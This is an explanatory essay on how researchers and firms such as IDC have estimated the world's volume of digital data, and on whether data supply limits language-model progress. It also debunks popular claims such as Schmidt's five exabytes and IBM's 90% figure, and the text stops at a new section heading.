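# How much information the world and its AI systems produce, and whether data supply limits AI progress

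## Bytes, tokens and the argument from abundant data

Digital content is anything people and machines record or send in binary form, such as messages, web pages, photographs, films, software and sensor readings. Researchers have tried to estimate its volume since the 1960s, and their figures have risen steeply. In recent years, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have used enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, to train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The amount of content the world produces and stores has therefore become part of a debate about how fast AI can improve. Some people expect the abundance of content to make AI systems ever more capable, while others expect suitable text to run short.

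People on both sides use "data" and "information" as though each word had a single meaning. Hilbert (2012), in *How to Measure “How Much Information”?*, introduced a collection of attempts to estimate national or world totals and found that they did not agree on how to define either word. In the debate about AI, "information" can mean bytes, information in the mathematician Claude Shannon's sense, tokens, or knowledge.

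### Four meanings of information

Bytes measure storage space. A bit is one binary digit, a 0 or a 1, and a byte is eight bits, enough to store one letter of plain English text. A thousand bytes make a kilobyte, and each unit after that is a thousand times larger than the last: megabyte, gigabyte, terabyte (10^12 bytes), petabyte (10^15), exabyte (10^18) and zettabyte (10^21). The headline estimates of the world's output use bytes. A byte count depends on the format at least as much as on the content, so an uncompressed scan of a blank page can take up more space than a whole novel in plain text.

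Information in Shannon's sense is what remains of a message after ideal compression. A sender can leave out any part that the receiver can work out from the rest, so only the unpredictable remainder needs bits. Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* measured that remainder for English. An alphabet of 26 equally likely letters would need 4.7 bits per letter. The figure falls to 4.14 after allowing for how common each letter is, to 3.56 after allowing for pairs of letters, and to roughly 2.3 for stretches of eight letters.

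There were no frequency tables for longer stretches of text, so Shannon had people guess the next letter of a passage they knew up to some point. After each guess, they learned the right answer and went on. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the subject guessed 89 correctly. From experiments like this, in which subjects knew up to 100 preceding letters, Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter, which makes it about three quarters redundant.

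Tokens are the units in which language models read and write. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, keeping common words whole and splitting rarer ones. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that an average token is about 0.8 of an English word, or four bytes of plain text. The ratio varies with the material. GPT-4's tokenizer averages about 4.4 characters per token on ordinary web pages and only 2.1 on modern Chinese poetry. The number of tokens used to represent an image is largely a design choice. The paper cites one estimate that an image is equivalent to at least three text tokens, notes that image encoders often use hundreds, and settles on about 30 as a middle value.

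Knowledge has no agreed unit. It depends on what a message means and what somebody can do with it, which Shannon's measure leaves out by design. A page of random letters carries more Shannon information than a page of physics because it is less predictable, but nobody learns anything from it. Some researchers have tried to express knowledge in bytes anyway. In 1986 Thomas Landauer used the rates at which people learn and forget to estimate that a human brain holds about 200 megabytes. Lesk's *How Much Information Is There In the World?* compared that estimate with the world's disk and tape storage in 1997. Hilbert defends counting quantity first, because without a count one cannot tell the effects of more information from those of better information. That seems right, though the harder task of measuring what people can learn from the information remains.

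### A page, a photograph and a minute of film

Lesk allowed 5,000 bytes for a sheet of text, one megabyte for a compressed photograph and five megabytes for each second of film. Google's *Understand and count tokens*, the documentation for its Gemini models, lists 258 tokens for each tile of an image and about 100 for each second of video at the default setting (about 300 at high resolution). The table combines these figures with the averages above and assumes that someone in the film talks throughout, at 120 words a minute.

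| | Bytes | Tokens | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page of text | 5,000 | about 1,250 | about 1,000 |
| Photograph | 1,000,000 | 258 per tile | none |
| Minute of film | 300,000,000 | about 6,000 | about 120 |

The minute of film takes up 60,000 times as many bytes as the page and about five times as many tokens, but it contains an eighth as many words. It takes up more bytes than Landauer estimated for everything an adult remembers, yet a viewer may learn less from it than a reader learns from the page.

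Compression widens the gap in size between text and pictures. At one bit per letter, the page shrinks to about 600 bytes. Pictures are harder to compress because much of their detail is unpredictable. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used a language model called Chinchilla to compress a sample of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, while small greyscale patches of photographs still needed more than 40%. These rates exclude the model itself, which at 140 gigabytes was far larger than the one-gigabyte samples. A photograph in a format such as JPEG is already compressed, so there is less left to remove.

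The token count of even a single page depends on its format. According to Google's *Count tokens for Gemini models*, Gemini processes PDF files as images, so a page that takes 1,250 tokens as plain text takes some multiple of 258 tokens as a PDF.

Japan's Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications faced this problem in the 1970s, when its "Information Flow Census" began by counting binary digits. According to Hilbert, its staff felt that images and voice made text look negligible, so they converted everything into words, counting a minute of radio or telephone speech as 120 words, a faxed picture page as 80 and a minute of television as 1,320. On that scale, a minute of television counts for about a third more than the page in the table. The conversion rates are open to dispute, but anyone who wants to add films to books has to choose some rate, and that choice largely determines which of them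 dominates the total.

### Stock and flow, originals and copies

A stock is an amount that exists at a given date, such as the books on a library's shelves, and a flow is an amount added or moved over a period, such as the books the library buys in a year. The market-research firm IDC (2025) publishes a well-known flow figure, the Global DataSphere, which covers all data created, captured, replicated and consumed in a year. A companion series, *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025-2029*, covers storage capacity and the data stored in it.

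The amount of data created in a year can far exceed the amount kept. Digitalisation World's *Data storage crisis ahead?* reported IDC's figure for new data in 2020 as 64.2 zettabytes. Less than 2% of that, or under 1.3 zettabytes, was kept into 2021, according to IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate*. The rest was either produced for immediate consumption or stored briefly and then overwritten.

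Filming a one-minute clip at the size in the table creates 300 megabytes. The platform that hosts it keeps several copies. Streaming it to a million people transmits 300 terabytes, and nearly all of their devices discard it afterwards. Depending on what an inventory counts, this one minute of new film can add anything from 300 megabytes to a million times as much. IDC's figure for photographs and video in 2026, 144 zettabytes, includes streams, broadcasts and copies as well as originals, as Playtech's *Omenirea va ajunge la 144 de zettabytes de fotografii și videoclipuri* (2026) points out.

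Paper had the same problem. Lesk worked out that the writing and printing paper made in the United States each year could hold 8,000 terabytes of text. If half the pages carried text and the average sheet existed in 100 copies, the new writing came to 40 terabytes, or 0.5% of the total.

Other inventories count capacity. *A review of large-scale 'How much information?' inventories* (Hilbert, 2015) reports that the world's broadcast receivers could have taken in 15.9 zettabytes in 2007 if they had run all day, but they ran for about three hours a day and took in 1.9. The review also compares two totals for 2000, about four exabytes of unique information produced that year and about 1,200 exabytes of installed capacity to store and communicate information. Both totals may be sound, but they measure different things, so a reader who compared them directly could mistake the 300-fold difference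 for a real change.

The amount of data relevant to AI training is less than the amount the world produces. Developers can train only on data that somebody has kept, and a second copy of a web page adds no new text.

### How a language model learns from tokens

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a run of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Its output depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers start with random parameters and run the model over a large body of text. At each position, the training program measures the error between the model's probabilities and the token that actually follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the parameters come to encode a good deal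 of grammar, fact and style, because these all help predict text. Developers then shape the model's behaviour and skills in later stages, called post-training.

This is Shannon's guessing game played by a machine, and the error is Shannon's measure. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the error is one bit; if it gave it one chance in 1,024, the error is ten bits. Delétang and colleagues explain why that number is also the size of a compressed file. A method called arithmetic coding starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next symbol a slice as wide as its probability. In their example, the letter A has a probability of 0.45 and takes the slice from 0 to 0.45. The next letter, I, takes 60% of that slice, leaving an interval 0.27 wide. Any number inside the final interval identifies the text. Better predictions leave a wider interval, and a number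 in a wider interval can be written with fewer binary digits, so the file is shorter. The theoretical minimum in this example is about 1.9 bits. Neural networks, which include language models, are now the best lossless compressors of text, according to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026).

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A standard approximation is

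C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes. D can exceed the size of the dataset, since developers may run through the same text more than once. Villalobos and colleagues, who later revised their paper to cover newer models, give the figures for Meta's Llama 3 of 2024: 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training at about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

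At four bytes a token, those 15 trillion tokens are about 60 terabytes of text. A zettabyte could hold about 17 million collections of that size. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, less than a four-hundredth of the size of its training text. Even compressed to 8.3% of its size, the rate Chinchilla reached on Wikipedia, the text would fill about five terabytes, so the parameters cannot hold a full copy of it and must mostly retain regularities.

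### The argument in four premises

The argument from abundant data runs as follows:

1. People and machines are producing digital content ever faster.
2. Much of that content is material a language model can learn from.
3. AI developers can obtain it.
4. More of it makes models far more capable.

Conclusion: abundant data will make AI systems far more capable.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. Premise 1 is about a flow of data, usually measured in bytes, while premise 2 is about content that a model can use, which is more naturally measured in tokens. Growth in zettabytes therefore supports premise 2 only when combined with evidence about what the new bytes contain. If the whole increase came from repeated streams of the same films, premise 1 would be true but would not support premise 2. Premise 3 is about access, since text that suits a model perfectly may be in private messages,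 behind a paywall or under a copyright that its owner enforces. Premise 4 is about what happens once a developer has the data, and its truth depends largely on the word "far". Extra text might always improve a model's predictions but only slightly, and better predictions don't by themselves mean that the model can do more for anyone.

The premises can fail separately, and each can fail partly or completely. If production stopped accelerating and held steady, premise 1 would be false as stated. But the stock could still grow as long as people kept more than they deleted, so a weaker version of the argument would survive. If premise 3 failed, plentiful new text would not help developers who could not get access to it.

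Premise 4 also depends on what is held fixed. Under the formula for training computation, using twice as many tokens requires either twice the computation, if the number of parameters is fixed, or a model half the size, if the computation is fixed. Anyone who defends the premise has to say which case they mean.

The argument from abundant data could have a false premise and still reach a true conclusion. AI systems might become far more capable through better algorithms, more computation or kinds of training that need little new text, rather than through abundant data.

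## How much digital content the world produces

The argument from abundant data starts with the premise that people and machines produce digital content ever faster. The evidence comes from a handful of inventories, which are all estimates because nobody can meter every phone, camera and hard disk. Researchers count items or devices, assume a number of bytes for each, and multiply. They disagree about what to count, and that choice can change the estimate more than any counting error.

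### Counting originals

A letter-writer guessed that the world held 12,000 petabytes of information, and Lesk checked the guess one medium at a time. The world's new writing came to 160 terabytes a year and its distinct television programmes to 80 petabytes. Telephone calls in the United States alone came to 4,000 petabytes a year. Lesk generally multiplied American figures by four to get world figures, which would give 16,000 petabytes of calls, so the guess seemed reasonable.

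The total is rough and mixes holdings, such as the Library of Congress's 3 petabytes, with yearly flows, such as calls. Lesk also mistakenly listed photographs at 520 petabytes, but 52 billion photographs at 10 kilobytes each make 520 terabytes. Neither problem changes the conclusion much, since calls make up most of the total either way.

Lesk mainly wanted to compare the total with the supply of storage. He thought that by 2000 manufacturers would probably be selling enough disk and tape to save everything people wrote, said, performed or photographed. After that, most storage would have to hold data made by computers, and people would never look at most of that data.

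Peter Lyman and Hal Varian, at the University of California, Berkeley, focused on new information produced in a given year. *How Much Information?* (Lyman and Varian, 2000) estimated that the world produced between one and two exabytes of unique information in 1999, or about 250 megabytes per person. The upper estimates came from the raw data, and the lower ones allowed for tighter compression and for duplicates. The allowance for duplicates was largely guesswork. For personal computer disks, it cut the estimate from 766,000 terabytes to 7,660, on the grounds that little of what people keep on their disks is unique.

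Their department, the School of Information Management and Systems, published a second inventory three years later. *How Much Information? 2003* estimated that the world stored about 5 exabytes of new information in 2002, with a range of 3.4 to 5.4. Magnetic media, mostly hard disks, held 92% of it, film 7% and paper 0.01%. Paper's share depends on the format used to measure it, because a year's original printing would take up 1,634 terabytes as high-resolution scans, 327 after compression and 33 as plain text.

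SIMS concluded that the yearly amount of new stored information had about doubled in three years. Its upper estimate rose by 2.2 exabytes between the two inventories, but 1.3 exabytes of that came from MiniDV camcorder tapes, audio MiniDiscs and flash memory, which the first inventory had left out. Without them, the estimate rose by about 28%. Some of the 1.3 exabytes was probably real growth from new devices, but the published tables don't show how much.

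SIMS also estimated that almost 18 exabytes of new information passed through telephones, radio, television and the internet in 2002. Phone calls made up 17.3 exabytes of this, but that figure is about eight times too high because SIMS confused bits with bytes. It calculated that 3,785 billion minutes of landline calls at 64 kilobits per second came to 15 exabytes. 64 kilobits are 8 kilobytes, so a minute of speech takes up 480 kilobytes and all the minutes together take up about 1.8 exabytes. The mobile figure has the same error.

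After both corrections, the electronic channels carried about 2.7 exabytes in 2002, roughly half of what people stored that year. SIMS had reported that they carried three and a half times what people stored. The first Berkeley inventory is closer to the corrected figures. It put all American phone calls in 1999 at under 0.6 exabytes, while the second put them at 9.25 exabytes for 2002, or about 1.2 after the correction.

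### Counting capacity

In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated how much the world's devices could hold, regardless of what was on them. They tracked 60 technologies from 1986 to 2007, including books, vinyl records, hard disks and memory cards. For each one, they multiplied the number of devices by the capacity of a device. They expressed the result in "optimally compressed" bytes to allow for differences in compression, since the same disk holds more songs or films when the files are packed more tightly.

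When the paper appeared in *Science*, the University of Southern California, where Hilbert worked, announced that the world's devices could hold at least 295 exabytes in 2007 and that digital capacity had first exceeded analogue capacity in 2002. Rashid's *World's Data Storage Capacity Reaches 295 Exabytes* reported that digital devices made up 25% of the total in 2000 and 94% in 2007. Paper's share fell from 0.33% in 1986 to 0.007% in 2007, although the amount stored on paper more than doubled, from 8.7 to 19.4 petabytes. Total capacity can therefore grow steeply while the part that is mostly text grows slowly.

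A follow-up article, *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012), raised the 2007 figure slightly, to 309 exabytes. The 1986 figure was 2.6 exabytes, so growth averaged about 25% a year. *Information Quantity* (Hilbert, 2017) extended the series to 4.6 zettabytes in 2014, which implies that growth sped up to about 47% a year after 2007.

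These figures are upper limits on how much data was stored. Hilbert and López had no reliable statistics on how full the world's disks were, so they counted an empty disk the same as a full one. They also counted every copy of the same program separately. The series is evidence that people bought far more storage, but only indirect evidence of how much data they stored, though they would hardly have kept buying disks if the old ones had stayed empty.

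### Counting every copy

IDC began its own series of estimates in 2007, and it is the only series that reaches the present. *The Expanding Digital Universe* (Gantz, Reinsel and colleagues, 2007) listed 49 types of device or application that could capture or create digital information. It estimated how many photographs, calls, songs and minutes of video these produced in a year, converted the results to megabytes, and then estimated how often people or machines copied each item. The total for 2006 was 161 exabytes.

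Copies made up three quarters of that total. IDC counted making a digital television programme as creation and each broadcast that somebody watched as replication. Ordinary office work multiplies data too. In *The Diverse and Exploding Digital Universe*, Gantz, Chute and colleagues (2008) traced a 1.1-megabyte email sent to four co-workers through mail servers, desktop files and backup tapes, and found that it took up about 30 times its original size.

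Some of the early growth also came from the switch from analogue to digital. IDC counted only digital information, and film, phone calls and television were all becoming digital in those years. A family that bought a digital television added to IDC's total even if it went on watching the same programmes.

Counting copies also explains why IDC reached the opposite conclusion to Lesk about storage. In its 2008 paper, IDC estimated that there were 281 exabytes of digital information in 2007 and 264 exabytes of space available to store it, and expected the gap to widen. Lesk had compared storage mainly with the information people originate, while IDC's total included many broadcasts and temporary copies that nobody meant to keep.

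IDC's totals kept rising. *The Digital Universe in 2020* (Gantz and Reinsel, 2012) gave 130 exabytes for 2005 and figures that imply about 2.8 zettabytes for 2012. *The Digitization of the World* (Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning, 2018) gave 33 zettabytes for 2018. IDC had by then renamed its total the Global Datasphere, which reached 64.2 zettabytes in 2020.

IDC's chief executive has presented the most recent figures as rates. Larini, in *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, gives 6.9 petabytes per second for 2025 and 17.1 for 2029. To get a yearly total, multiply by the number of seconds in a year:

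60 × 60 × 24 × 365 = 31,536,000 seconds

6.9 × 10^15 bytes × 31,536,000 ≈ 2.18 × 10^23 bytes, or about 218 zettabytes.

The same calculation for 2029 gives about 539 zettabytes. Both rates come from a forecast IDC published in May 2025, so even the 2025 figure is a projection.

On IDC's numbers, Premise 1 is true only in absolute terms: output is growing by more zettabytes each year, but at a lower percentage rate. The average yearly increase rose from about 6 zettabytes in the 2010s to about 31 since 2020. The growth rate fell from about 49% a year between 2010 and 2020 to about 28% a year between 2020 and 2025, and IDC expects about 25% a year up to 2029.

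### IDC's forecasts and its later figures

IDC's forecasts have been too low. Gantz and Reinsel noted that in 2007 it expected 988 exabytes for 2010, and later revised that to 1,227 "based on actuals". IDC also raised its forecasts for 2020 well before that year. Slides from EMC, a maker of storage systems that sponsored the research, describe the 2012 forecast of 40 zettabytes as 14% above previous ones, so the earlier forecasts were about 35 zettabytes. *Zettabytes of rubbish data* (Bennett, 2021) notes that the forecast was 44 zettabytes by about 2018, and that IDC then reported 64.2.

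| Year | IDC's earlier forecast | IDC's later figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 255 exabytes | 281 exabytes | 10% |
| 2010 | 988 exabytes | 1,227 exabytes | 24% |
| 2020 | 44 zettabytes | 64.2 zettabytes | 46% |
| 2025 | 175 zettabytes | 218 zettabytes (projected) | about 25% |

The growth of data seems to keep surprising the people who study it most closely, though IDC attributed some of the unexpected growth in 2020 to the pandemic, when many more people worked, studied and entertained themselves at home.

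But the later figures are new estimates by the same firm, not independent measurements, and the method can change between estimates. IDC attributed the 10% revision for 2007 partly to faster sales of cameras and digital televisions and partly to a better way of estimating copies. It also covered more kinds of device over time, with over 70 categories by 2018. The table therefore shows how far IDC has revised its own numbers, but not how accurate either column is.

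### Why the totals do not form one curve

These figures do not form a single trend because they measure different things. SIMS tried to count original information that somebody stored, while IDC included copies, as well as broadcasts and calls that nobody stored. Going from SIMS's 5 exabytes for 2002 to IDC's 161 for 2006 would give a 32-fold rise in four years, but most of it would come from this difference in what was counted. Popular claims about how recent output compares with all earlier history often depend on combining figures in this way.

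Joining the storage figures, by contrast, understates growth. Hilbert's 4.6 zettabytes for 2014 and IDC's 6.7 for 2020 would imply that the world's storage grew by only 6% or 7% a year, whereas IDC put the growth at about 19%. The two figures are not comparable because Hilbert counts optimally compressed bytes, while IDC counts the terabytes that manufacturers ship.

| Source | What it counts | Year | Total |
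|---|---|---|---|
| Lesk | Holdings and yearly flows together | mid-1990s | about 12 exabytes |
| SIMS | New information stored in the year | 2002 | about 5 exabytes |
| Hilbert and López | Capacity of all storage devices | 2007 | 295 exabytes |
| Gantz and colleagues | Digital data created, captured and copied in the year | 2007 | 281 exabytes |
| IDC | Data created, captured, copied and consumed in the year | 2025 | about 218 zettabytes |

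The two figures for 2007 are within 5% of each other, but they measure different things, so the match doesn't confirm either one. One is the capacity of all the world's storage media, including books and record collections. The other is a year's traffic in digital data, most of which was not saved.

Hilbert and López found that the gap between capacity and use in 2007 was even larger for the internet than for broadcasting. If every subscriber had used the full speed of their connection all day, the network would have carried 13.6 zettabytes that year. Counting only the roughly 1.6 hours a day that people reported being online reduces the figure to 907 exabytes. The main networks actually carried about 68 exabytes, because a connection sits idle while its user reads. The highest of these figures is 200 times the lowest. Hilbert and López consider all such measures valid and think the choice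 among them depends on what the researcher wants to know.

Consumption grows more slowly than production because people's time is limited. Lyman and Varian reported that American households spent 3,324 hours a year on television, radio, print, games and the internet in 1992 and were projected to spend 3,380 in 2000, a rise of less than 2% during a period when supply grew dramatically. People can still consume more bytes as pictures get sharper, but production has grown so much that a rising share of it must go unseen.

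The amount of data created is the closest of these quantities to what premise 1 is about. According to its sales page, IDC's paid report separates data created or captured from data replicated or consumed, but IDC has made only two percentages public.

### How much is original, and how much people keep

According to Larini, only about a tenth of the data in IDC's total is original, and the rest is "mostly regurgitation". That would be about 22 zettabytes of original data in 2025. In 2007 IDC estimated that a quarter was original, or about 40 of the 161 exabytes for 2006. If the two percentages mean the same thing, original content grew about 540-fold between 2006 and 2025, while the total grew about 1,350-fold. So streaming and backups have inflated the total a good deal, but the amount of new material has still increased enormously. IDC defined "original" broadly in 2007, counting phone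 calls and recorded pictures as well as the keystrokes in an email.

People and organisations kept under 2% of the new data created in 2020. Gantz and Reinsel give unrecorded phone calls, packets passing through routers, and overwritten surveillance footage as examples of data that nobody keeps. Bennett reported that IDC expected data to grow by 23% a year and storage capacity by only 19%, so the kept share may well have fallen since 2020.

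Multiplying the two percentages probably gives a wrong estimate of how much original data from 2025 survives. The result would be 0.2%, or about 0.4 zettabytes, but the percentages come from different years, and multiplying them assumes that people keep originals and copies at the same rate. People may keep originals more often, since a family saves its own photographs but not the films it streams. However, cameras and sensors also produce original data, which their owners routinely erase.

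### Which figures deserve trust

Companies that sell storage paid for much of this research. EMC sponsored IDC's 2007, 2008 and 2012 papers, and the disk maker Seagate sponsored the 2018 one. Tom's Hardware's *Storage study shows billions and billions of gigabytes served* (2007) remarked that the figures in the first IDC paper read like an advertisement for a storage vendor. EMC also funded the first Berkeley inventory, and Microsoft Research, Intel, Hewlett-Packard and EMC funded the second. None of this shows that a sponsor altered a number, but companies that sell disks benefit from a large total and from talk of a storage gap, and IDC produced both by counting every copy.

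Openness about method is a better guide to an estimate's reliability than funding. Hilbert and López deserve the most trust because their paper was peer-reviewed and they published a 302-page account of their method, which cites more than 1,100 sources. Readers can use it to trace individual figures, such as the one for vinyl records. However, their storage series stops in 2014, and it measures capacity to store data, which is only an indirect measure of how much is produced.

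The Berkeley figures are weaker as totals because they depend heavily on guesses about duplication. But SIMS printed its inputs and marked its doubtful assumptions with question marks, so a reader can find the error in the telephone figure and correct it with simple arithmetic. The estimate of 5 exabytes of stored information is usable as an order of magnitude, unlike the estimate of 18 exabytes of electronic flows.

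IDC's current figures can't be checked this way. The earlier papers outlined the method and some of the assumptions, but for the 2025 to 2029 forecast, the method and the list of changes from the previous forecast are both in a 22-page report that IDC sells. An outsider cannot tell how much of the rise from 64.2 to 218 zettabytes comes from people and machines producing more data and how much comes from IDC counting more of it.

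There is little other data for the years since 2014, so IDC's totals are useful mainly for their direction and rough size. The upward trend seems reliable. If the projection for 2025 were double the true figure, the true figure would be 109 zettabytes, still more than three times IDC's estimate for 2018. Hilbert's independent series also shows growth over an earlier period, with storage capacity rising 15-fold between 2007 and 2014.

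## The claim that recent output exceeds all earlier history

In 2010 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, said that people had created five exabytes of information between the dawn of civilisation and 2003, and were now creating that much every two days. By 2011 IBM was telling customers that 90% of the world's data was less than two years old. Journalists, officials and consultants repeated both claims for years. Neither is accurate for everything people have created, although weaker versions are.

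### Schmidt's five exabytes

Schmidt made the claim several times in 2010. RJMetrics (2011) quoted it from a Google event called Atmosphere. Edgar's *Fact-checking the information exa-ggeration* quoted it from a shareholder meeting, where Schmidt put the earlier total at "exactly five exabytes". He repeated the claim on 4 August at the Techonomy conference near Lake Tahoe. According to History of Information's *Eric Schmidt Reports that "Every Two Days We Create as Much Information"*, he said there that the growth came from user-generated content such as pictures, instant messages and tweets.

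Berkeley's *How Much Information?* (2003) estimates that the world stored five exabytes of new information in 2002 and, in a revised figure, two to three exabytes in 1999. Those two years together therefore exceed Schmidt's total for all of history. Others had already used the five-exabyte figure for a single year. TechRadar's *Too much data, not enough space* contrasted IDC's 161 exabytes for 2006 with "the relatively tiny five exabytes generated in 2003", although the Berkeley figure was for 2002.

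The other half of Schmidt's claim fits IDC's figures fairly well. IDC's total for 2010 was 1,227 exabytes, or about 6.7 exabytes every two days. But if only a quarter of that was original, as IDC estimated for 2006, the world took about six days to create five exabytes of original data. Schmidt could have said with reasonable accuracy that people and machines now created about as much in a week as people had stored in all of 2002.

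The claim grew as it spread. Quotewise, a collection of quotations, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis as adding that by 2013 the world would produce five exabytes every ten minutes. That would be 263 zettabytes a year, about 60 times IDC's figure for 2013, which was 4.4 zettabytes according to EMC's *Digital Universe Invaded By Sensors* (2014). Schmidt also accepted a forecast that information would soon double every 11 hours, according to MediaPost's *In Two Years, Information Will Double Every 11-Hours*. At that rate, a single bit would become more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80) in roughly four months.

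### "All words ever spoken"

Five exabytes was also an earlier estimate of all the words human beings have ever spoken. The Berkeley researchers included it in a table of comparisons to help readers picture an exabyte, and they took many of the table's entries from *Data Powers of Ten*, a web page by Roy Williams of Caltech. Williams rounded every figure to 1, 2 or 5 times a power of ten, so the match between the speech estimate and the total for 2002 isn't much of a coincidence. In *Information* (2022), the mathematician John Baez describes the speech figure as a rough order-of-magnitude guess.

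The *New York Times* editorial *Trying to Measure the Amount of Information That Humans Create* (Klinkenborg, 2003) reported that people stored about five exabytes in 2002, and then that this equals all the words spoken "since the dawn of time". Edgar traces Schmidt's claim to the speech comparison. It seems more likely that Schmidt combined the two, because the number and date in his claim fit the Berkeley estimate for 2002 and the span of history fits the speech comparison.

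Klinkenborg also said that telephone traffic in 2002, at 17 exabytes, was more than three times all the words humans had ever spoken. This is impossible, since most of that traffic was spoken words. The Berkeley researchers had measured phone calls as audio, but the estimate of five exabytes for all human speech could be roughly right only if the speech were transcribed.

In November 2003, Mark Liberman, a phonetician at the University of Pennsylvania, calculated how much storage all human speech would need as audio. Wikipedia's *Zettabyte* (2012) gives his result as 42 zettabytes, for sound sampled 16,000 times a second at 16 bits a sample. At 32,000 bytes a second, that is enough for about 42 billion years of talk. Boing Boing's *How many bytes to store all human speech, ever?* quotes Liberman's conclusion that five exabytes is about 8,000 times too small.

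Liberman conceded that the original figure might refer to text, but pointed out that most human languages have had no written form. If speech is stored as text, five exabytes is at least conceivable. At 120 words a minute and five bytes a word, Liberman's 42 billion years of talk would come to about 13 exabytes. JonLuca, a blogger looking for an upper bound, multiplied 108 billion people by 420 million words each, assumed long German words, and got 518 exabytes. The real figure is probably above five exabytes, possibly far above.

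Schmidt's comparison fails if "information" includes speech. At five exabytes every two days, the world would need 46 years to produce 42 zettabytes. Even in 2018, IDC's total for the year was only 33 zettabytes.

### How the 90% claim spread

IBM was using the 90% figure by April 2011, when it wrote in a newspaper advertisement, *Smarter Computing* (2011), that the world created 2.5 quintillion bytes a day, "so much that 90% of the data in the world today" came from the last two years. IBM gave no source. A quintillion bytes is an exabyte, so IBM's daily figure equals Schmidt's five exabytes every two days, and the two claims may share an origin. In October IBM repeated the daily figure and the 90% figure in a press release about a survey of marketing executives, which appears in StorageNewsletter's *Every Day We Create 2.5 Quintillion Bytes of Data* (2011).

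The wording soon became more sweeping. Parker (2012), in *Big Data*, noticed that a BBC article had changed IBM's "data in the world today" to "all information ever created". By the end of the year, an article quoted in Legally Sociable's *Claim* (2012) had extended this to everything "ever created by our species". Legally Sociable objected that the figure could only refer to recorded data, since people expressed themselves long before computers. In a MediaPost report, a marketing manager attributed a figure of 92% to IBM but conceded that it might be "self-serving".

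In May 2013 the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF published *Big Data, for Better or Worse*, an article by Åse Dragland that opens with the 90% claim. Later writers could then cite a research institute for a figure that IBM had used in its advertising two years earlier.

By January 2016, a version of the claim had appeared with 12 months in place of two years. In *Tracing a data factoid*, the statistician Thomas Lumley followed it to a *Huffington Post* story that credited the firm Constellation Research. But a 2015 presentation by the software company Oracle cited the same firm for the two-year version, so Lumley suspected that the 12-month claim was an altered version of IBM's. *How Much Data Do We Create Every Day?* (Marr, 2018), published in *Forbes*, repeated both of IBM's figures unchanged seven years after the advertisement. The government website Digital Luxembourg also carries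 both.

### What growth rate would make it true

The share of all output that dates from the last two years depends only on the growth rate, provided that growth has been steady for a long time. Suppose that yearly output grows at a rate g, so that g = 0.25 means 25% a year. The running total of everything ever produced then grows at the same rate. Two years ago it was smaller by a factor of (1 + g)^2, so the older output makes up 1/(1 + g)^2 of today's total, and the rest is new:

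share from the last two years = 1 − (1 + g)^−2

For the last two years to account for 90% of all output to date, (1 + g)^2 must equal 10, where g is the annual growth rate. Output would therefore have to grow by a factor of about 3.2 every year. For the last 12 months to account for 90%, it would have to grow tenfold every year.

| Growth in yearly output | Where the rate comes from | Share from the last two years |
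|---|---|---|
| 23% | IDC's forecast for 2020 to 2025 | 34% |
| 28% | IDC's later figures for 2020 and 2025 | 39% |
| 41% | Doubling every two years | 50% |
| 62% | IDC's estimate for 2009 | 62% |
| 216% | Needed for the claim | 90% |

Bennett reported the 23% forecast, and the 62% comes from EMC's *Study Projects Nearly 45 Fold Annual Data Growth by 2020* (2010). In June 2011, two months after IBM's advertisement, EMC's *World Data More Than Doubling Every Two Years* (2011) announced the doubling rate and a forecast of 1.8 zettabytes for that year. IBM and EMC, which both sold storage systems, were publishing incompatible figures at the same time, since doubling every two years gives 50%, or slightly more if doubling takes a little less than two years.

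Growth has not been perfectly steady, but IDC's yearly totals contradict the claim even without the formula. The totals for 2010 and 2011 add up to about 3.0 zettabytes. For that to be 90% of all data produced up to then, all earlier output could total only 0.34 zettabytes, but IDC's figures for 2005, 2006 and 2007 alone add up to 0.57.

IBM's two figures also became inconsistent as people repeated them. If output had grown 3.2-fold every year, 2.5 exabytes a day in 2011 would have become nearly 8,000 exabytes a day by 2018. If it had stayed at 2.5 exabytes a day, as Marr's article implies, the last two years could account for at most two sevenths (29%) of the output since 2011.

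IBM's original wording might have been true if "the data in the world today" meant only data still in storage, because people delete things. According to Lumley, contributors to a sceptics' website found the claim plausible in 2012 on the assumption that it referred to data in permanent storage. Hilbert's figures imply that the world's storage capacity grew by a factor of 2.16 every two years between 2007 and 2014. If the amount stored grew at the same rate, 90% of it would be under two years old only if people had deleted or overwritten 78% of what they had two years earlier. That is possible for surveillance footage and backups, but much less likely for photographs and archives. The 90% would also partly measure how fast people delete data. This reading doesn't support the versions about all information ever created, because those include deleted data.

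Mixing stocks with flows can produce an even higher share. Tech Expectations' *99.8 percent of the world's data* divided IDC's 7.2 zettabytes for 2012 and 2013 by the sum of that amount and Lesk's 12 exabytes from the 1990s. It left out nearly everything produced in between. Adding only IDC's totals for 2005 to 2007, 2010 and 2011 lowers the share to about two thirds.

IDC's numbers do support a weaker claim. At 28% annual growth, slightly more than half of all the data ever created comes from the most recent three years, and about 90% from the most recent nine or so. But any quantity that grows exponentially for long enough has a recent period that outweighs all earlier history. If it doubles every 20 years, that period is the last 20 years, even though growth is under 4% a year. So the comparison is not evidence that data is growing unusually fast, still less that its growth is accelerating.

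### Books, office paper and speech

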